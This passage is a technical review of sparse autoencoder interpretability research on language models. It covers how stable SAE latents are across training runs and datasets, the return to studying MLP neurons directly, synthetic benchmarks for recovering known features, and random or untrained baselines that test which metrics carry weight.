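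Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the subspaces they spanned did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked almost as well on another run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often yield different axes for the same region of activation space. A synthetic test showed that this can happen. When the true features occupied few dimensions, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

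However, the GPT-2 region had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full 768, so recovering the region again is a much weaker result than recovering a particular direction. A large pool of rare but real features could also produce the pattern if they all lay in that region and each run learned a different sample of them.

Stitching, which Bussmann and Leask used on SAEs of different sizes, could help separate the two explanations. Adding an unstable latent from one run to another run's reconstruction should lower the error if the second run lacks the feature, and raise it if the two runs differ only in their axes.

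### When agreement misleads

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether latents that match across SAEs correspond to true features. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 512 features in 256 dimensions. Latents that closely matched one in the other SAE also tended to match a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. But about 5 or 15 latents per SAE, depending on the run, matched across SAEs without resembling any true feature. These latents rarely fired, so checking how often latents fire would catch many of them.

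Marks and colleagues then trained the SAEs together with a penalty for disagreement. This recovered more of the true features on the synthetic data. On a language model, though, SAEs trained this way would agree partly because the loss rewards agreement, so their agreement would no longer be independent evidence.

Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between runs when fewer latents were active, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too few active latents make an SAE mix correlated features. If both results hold for the same SAE, lowering the number of active latents (L0) could make its latents more reproducible but less accurate. Song and colleagues report that agreement drops when L0 is very low or very high, and they suggest choosing the L0 at which agreement peaks. That choice would need checking against labelled concepts, because a mixture of features that lowers the loss can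 recur in every run.

### Different training text

Peng and colleagues changed the data instead of the seed. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text: their full corpus, the datasets built from Wikipedia, the datasets not built from it, and two random groups of datasets. For each pair of collections, between 26% and 59% of the directions had a one-to-one match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With PCA, at most 15% matched, with a median of 1%. Matching the SAE latents by the correlation between their activations gave a range of 22% to 61%. Features that occurred often in both collections were more likely to match, as the recovery principle implies.

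Similar data alone would not produce this much overlap, because PCA would then show it too. But PCA is a weak baseline here, because when two directions have almost the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate the components between them, even if the network's features stay fixed. Some of the five collections also share datasets, which should raise the overlap for those pairs. The match rate between two seeds on the same text would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the data.

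The threshold of 0.7, which Peng and colleagues took from Paulo and Belrose, easily excludes chance, since random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never come that close. It is a poor test of whether two latents mean the same thing. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, and only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Matches also don't carry over from one pair to the next. If latent A has a cosine of 0.7 with B, and B has a cosine of 0.7 with C, the cosine between A and C can be as low as

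$$2(0.7)^2-1=-0.02 .$$

At a cosine threshold of about 0.7, a latent can match one latent in each of two other runs even when those two are at right angles to each other. In practice, many matches are well above the threshold, because the cosines that Paulo and Belrose measured fall into a high group and a low group. For pairs near 0.7, researchers still need to compare the inputs that activate each latent.

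### Reading the neurons directly

A bigger change of method is to do without a dictionary. Most layers of a language model contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that reads the model's running activation vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds its activation $a_j$ times a fixed vector $w_j$, so the whole block adds

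$$\sum_j a_j w_j .$$

A neuron thus has a strength and a direction, like an SAE latent, but finding it doesn't require training a dictionary. The network also applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so rotating the neuron axes would change what the block computes.

Interpretability researchers had largely given up on neurons as units of analysis. Bricken and colleagues could not form a hypothesis about the median neuron in their one-layer model. Several studies in 2026 revisited that conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing circuits, the chains of components behind a particular behaviour.

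*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) makes the broadest claim. Its preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to gradual generalisation during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

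Cammarata also retrained an image model at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. In smaller versions one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in larger ones separate neurons covered specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, but it occurred in the network's own neurons, without an SAE. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

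In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its MLP blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one function or one that clearly dominated, although some mixed unrelated functions. A language model given a short description of a neuron could tell text that activates that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

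inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 across all layers. That is thousands of neurons per layer, far more than the 200 or so active latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for SAEs on one layer of a smaller Gemma model. The loss limits are not the same, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that neurons give a much longer description of each token.

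In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that how the models assign tokens to experts explained much of the neurons' apparent selectivity. The neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method grouped the tokens instead. No one has yet run the same check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron responds to unrelated subjects, but its output is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower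 claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron that never adds two unrelated concepts at once could still add different concepts on different occasions.

These results support the view that some of the separation exists in the network itself. The network was trained without an SAE loss, so an SAE's sparsity penalty cannot have produced the structure of these neurons. The results also weaken the case for learning a dictionary of MLP neurons. If most neurons already have one main role, a dictionary may mainly regroup units that a researcher could study directly, and add the biases of its own loss.

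### Why the residual stream is different

Most of the SAEs that researchers have compared for absorption, dictionary size and sparsity describe the residual stream, which has no neurons. After moving the normalisation scales into the neighbouring weights, one could rotate the stream and reverse the rotation wherever a layer reads from it without changing the model's outputs. The computation therefore does not single out any set of axes in the stream, whereas it does inside an MLP block.

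The vectors $w_j$ are natural candidates for feature directions, but the residual stream also contains the token's embedding and the output of every earlier attention layer. Many neurons may also contribute to one concept. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A dictionary could still be useful if it combined such contributions into one direction.

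Neurons could also provide an independent check on residual-stream SAEs, because a neuron's output direction does not depend on the SAE's seed. Researchers could test whether latents that reappear in nearly every run are closer than unstable latents to the output direction of a neuron or a small group of related neurons. If they are, that would be evidence that the stable latents reflect the network's own components. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since attention layers might have written the features instead.

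### Which text the neurons were tested on

The choice of text may matter as much for neurons as for dictionaries. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which documents the Goodfire results of Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues are based on. It proposes repeating the tests on nonsense text, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A neuron that seems to have one function on ordinary text might have another on text like this. Shone and Dunlap list a similar finding among the older objections to neurons, namely that explanations of the same neuron can change with the dataset.

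Tigges and colleagues had a language model write text using only the written descriptions of neurons, and this text made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore capture more than a list of examples from that corpus. But this method searches for stronger examples of a function already known, so it would probably miss an unrelated second function. A more direct test would be to search for inputs that activate a neuron strongly but do not fit its description.

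## Tests against known features, random dictionaries and untrained networks

Latents that reappear across seeds, texts and methods may still not match a language model's true features, which nobody knows. For firmer evidence, researchers have generated activations from features they chose, so that they can count how many an SAE recovers. They have also replaced part of an SAE, or a whole network, with random numbers. If a score stays high afterwards, it did not depend on what they replaced.

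### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, about 20 per input, and the SAEs were set to match, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. This test had 32 features per dimension, whereas earlier synthetic tests typically had about two.

When all features fired equally often, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 counted as a match. These three designs still explained about 67% of the variance.

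The test is close to the limit of what any method could do. In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, finding which $K$ of $m$ features are active takes roughly $K\ln(m/K)$ measurements, up to a constant factor. Here that is $20\ln 160\approx 101$, and each activation has 100 numbers. TopK's success shows that the activations contain enough information to find the active features, which would have been in doubt if every design had failed.

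It also suggests that the problem lies in training. The number of active features varies between inputs, mostly from 11 to 29, so BatchTopK's flexible allocation should suit the data better than TopK's fixed 20. Korznikov and colleagues think that the fixed number leaves training less room to settle on a different representation. Starting a BatchTopK SAE from TopK's solution would test this. If the SAE stayed there, its usual failure would be due to poor optimisation. If it moved away, that would mean its loss is lower for the wrong dictionary.

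In a second test, the features' firing rates ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 316,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, as Peng and colleagues' theory predicts.

These percentages count rare and common features equally. If each SAE recovered exactly the most common features, TopK's 43% would account for about 99% of all firings, so the features it missed would rarely fire. The 7–9% recovered by the other designs would account for only 50–59% of firings, which is still a serious failure.

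### A benchmark with nested features

Features in a language model are unlikely to be independent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child fires only with its parent and siblings never fire together. Features also have weak random correlations, and a few are much more common than the rest. About 34 are active per input. By the compressed-sensing rule, this requires roughly 210 of the 768 dimensions, so this data set is much less crowded than the previous one.

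Each latent served as a classifier for the feature whose direction it matched best. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Each probe also had the advantage of a tuned threshold, whereas a latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. Still, the probes' success shows that the activations contained enough information to identify these features almost perfectly.

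Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance of any design, but their latents were among the worst at matching the true features. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the remaining error. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance while their latents got worse. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions, which makes it easier to reduce an error by activating a latent for the wrong feature.

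No sparsity level solved the problem. Raising L0 made each latent fire more often when its feature was present, but also when the feature was absent.

The SAEs' small size may explain part of their failures, since they had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. But feature hedging made imperfect scores likely for any SAE design this narrow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, not the assumption that features are linear. Nonlinearity cannot explain the failures, because the data are linear by construction. But the variations they reported changed the overlap, correlations, frequencies, strengths and hierarchy of the features, not the number of latents. Training SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same data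 would show how much the small size lowered the scores.

The number of latents cannot explain every failure, since three designs failed in the 100-dimensional test even though they had exactly as many latents as features. But that test was much more crowded.

The two teams also rank the designs differently. When Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench with their own experiment's settings, TopK SAEs had the highest average similarity to the true features, at 0.64 for an L0 of 20 and 0.83 for an L0 of 100. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest, at 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, but they ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The similarity measures differ somewhat, but differences in training are a more likely cause of the reversal. Many Matryoshka latents almost never fired at low L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had written a special auxiliary loss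 to revive them. Rankings of SAE designs on synthetic data therefore depend partly on how well each team trained them.

### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations, researchers have to rely on indirect scores. To find out whether high scores require a learned dictionary, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three partly random versions:

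- **Frozen decoder:** every latent keeps a random direction, and training adjusts the encoder.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The random baselines scored close to trained SAEs on the main measures. For interpretability, again measured by the accuracy of predictions from a latent's description, the baselines scored 0.87 and trained SAEs scored 0.90. For probing, which uses only the best single latent for each concept, the baselines scored 0.69 and trained SAEs scored 0.72. For causal editing, measured on the RAVEL benchmark, the baselines scored 0.73 and trained SAEs scored 0.72.

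However, the baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. The table gives the scores of each BatchTopK version at an L0 of 160.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
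| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder in the table also contains some information about the network, because its random directions follow the covariance of Gemma's activations. Its explained variance falls to 0.430 when the directions are drawn uniformly.

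The editing scores hardly distinguish a trained dictionary from a useless one. RAVEL averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of other attributes, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen JumpReLU dictionary explained none of the variance and was no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. A small gap in editing scores is therefore weak evidence that the two dictionaries are equally good.

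Across two SAE designs and three layers in two models, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 41 of 60 comparisons of probing and editing with a single latent. Each comparison used only three runs per version, so the other 19 are weak evidence that trained SAEs and the baselines perform equally well.

### What a soft-frozen direction can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the most surprising baseline, since it matches the trained SAE on editing. But its directions may not be as random as they sound. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction, its final direction can be

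$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training is free to choose $u$, so the latent may contain a learned component of length 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that this freedom is too small to matter. They calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the starting directions is less than $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match, but not a partial one. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to any particular feature, so a soft-frozen latent can turn towards the feature until their cosine is about 0.6. Without training, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature.

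A partial match may be enough for editing. To add 1 unit of $u$, the latent must fire at 1.67, which also adds 1.33 units of $r$. Since $r$ is random, this changes a readout along another given direction by only about 0.03. The random component adds a large reconstruction error, but it need not disturb the attributes tested in RAVEL.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, which help test this objection. The last row below shows the frozen decoder with uniformly drawn directions, which has no learned component.

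| Minimum cosine with starting direction | Longest possible learned component | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |

They take the stability of editing scores between 0.80 and 0.95 as evidence that the metric is insensitive to learned directions. But scores drop most when the last learned component is removed. A learned component of at most 0.31 closes about three quarters of the editing gap between the frozen and fully trained decoders, and about 60% of the gap in explained variance. These shares are approximate, because editing scores vary by roughly 0.03 to 0.05 between runs. The results suggest that the soft-frozen decoder does well largely because of what it learns.

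Researchers could test whether the soft-frozen SAE is a distorted copy of the fully trained one by subtracting the starting direction from each soft-frozen direction and comparing the remainder with the trained direction for the same latent. They could match the latents this way because both SAEs began with the same random directions. If the remainders matched the trained directions far more closely than chance, the soft-frozen SAE would be a distorted copy, and its high scores would not show that random directions suffice.

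### Which scores can bear weight

Interpretability and probing scores depend on when latents fire, so they may not measure decoder directions at all. Chanin tested this in the audit of SAEBench by shuffling the decoder of a public Gemma Scope SAE, so each latent kept its firing pattern but received another latent's direction. The test also included the original SAE and a version with random weights and about the same L0.

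| Version | Probing, five latents | Interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made the decoder useless but left the probing and interpretability scores almost unchanged, so those scores cannot test whether a frozen decoder has the right directions. The encoder trained with the frozen decoder was free to learn, so good scores on these two measures are unsurprising. Explained variance and causal editing do use the decoder, and the fully frozen decoder did much worse on both than the trained SAE at this layer.

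For interpretability and probing, the relevant baseline is the frozen encoder. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Its probing score was 0.638, compared with 0.721 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues note that 0.638 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a labelled concept by chance. The random SAE's five-latent score of 0.744 is also well above 0.5. A probing score should therefore be compared with that of a random SAE of the same size, not with 0.5.

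Chanin reran each test five times on the same SAE to calculate how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable. For one-latent probing, the threshold is about 0.035, so the main reported gap, between 0.69 and 0.72, could be noise. The threshold is 0.004 for a newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, and for RAVEL's combined score. For the interpretability score, it is about 0.016.

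A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also checked some of the tests on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. For features that the SAEs had room to represent, probing accuracy generally rose with the quality of the decoder directions. But with 16 latents per probe, accuracy on single features exceeded 0.99 for nearly every trained SAE, while the average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing is therefore better at identifying a bad dictionary than at distinguishing a good one from an excellent one.

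Two other scores failed. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the latents for one class damages only that class's probe. At its standard setting, its score barely correlated with the quality of the directions. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs trained longer on Gemma-2-2B.

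The larger version of the probing test and RAVEL's combined score are therefore the most useful for comparing dictionaries on real activations, provided that a random baseline shows how much of the scale is informative. Chanin could not check RAVEL or interpretability against known features, because both require real language. Even the better tests are poor at detecting small design changes. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

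### Untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they used the weights from before training, and in others they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained token embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

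They then scored the interpretability of 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, latents from the trained and randomised networks had similar scores, while the control was near chance. In smaller models, the trained network had a clearer advantage. Reconstruction scores were also often similar between the trained and randomised networks.

One explanation is that text is already sparse and a random network preserves this structure. Suppose the input to a layer is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse code and the columns of $D$ are feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

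$$Wx=(WD)z .$$

An SAE can still find a sparse description because the code is the same even though the directions have changed. Token identity is an extreme case, since each position holds exactly one token. If a token has the same embedding each time it appears, a random network can preserve a recognisable trace of it without having learned anything about language.

Random networks may also add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks with one hidden layer. Even when the input was Gaussian noise with no sparse features, SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely as when the input had such features. A good sparse reconstruction may therefore partly reflect the architecture. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in randomised language models.

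A latent that fires on only one token can get a high interpretability score because it is easy to describe and the description predicts its firing well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In randomised networks, most of the activity was concentrated on one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained network, it spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected if latents come to represent more abstract concepts.

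This measure should be used with interpretability scores, because the noise control had a wide spread without representing anything abstract. A latent that responds to many different words and has an accurate description is better evidence of learning than one that passes only one of these tests.

Dictionary size may help explain why the gap shrank in larger models. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The smallest model's SAEs had about 33,000 latents and the largest model's had about 262,000, so the larger dictionaries had room for several latents per token. But varying the size from about 12,000 to 98,000 latents on Pythia-160M changed the results little, so size is probably not the whole explanation.

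The control is also evidence against the strongest version of the view that the training objective creates the separation. Its SAEs had the same sparsity constraint as the others, but nothing recurred in their inputs, and their latents were almost impossible to describe. Recognisable concepts therefore required some regularity in the activations as well as sparsity, whether the network had learned that regularity or passed it on from the text.

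Trained and random networks are easier to tell apart in board games. Heap and colleagues cite work by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to rare symbols in the input, so a random network cannot simply pass them on.

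### What a shared score proves

A high score is evidence for a claim only if the score would probably be lower when the claim is false. Each random baseline checks this for a different claim. An untrained network has no learned concepts, a frozen decoder has no learned directions, and a frozen encoder has no learned firing patterns. When a baseline scores as high as the real SAE, the score gives little support to the corresponding claim but does not refute it.

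For example, SAEs for a trained and an untrained network might each have a latent that fires on the word "Paris". Each SAE has separated a recurring pattern in the activations, and "fires on Paris" describes both latents accurately, but that does not show that the trained network has a concept of the city. Better evidence would be that the trained network's latent also fires on "the French capital", and that changing it alters the model's answers about the city without affecting unrelated ones.

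Averages over many latents can hide such differences, so researchers also need baselines for individual latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared each of 512 highly active latents from Pythia-70M with a knockoff, an artificial variable built to have the same correlations with the other latents but no additional information about the labels. The method selected 129 latents that predicted the sentiment of film reviews sufficiently better than their knockoffs, with a target of at most 10% false selections. Enkhbayar describes the remaining three quarters as noise or spurious correlations, but the test covered only sentiment, so a latent that perfectly tracked Korean text would also fail it.
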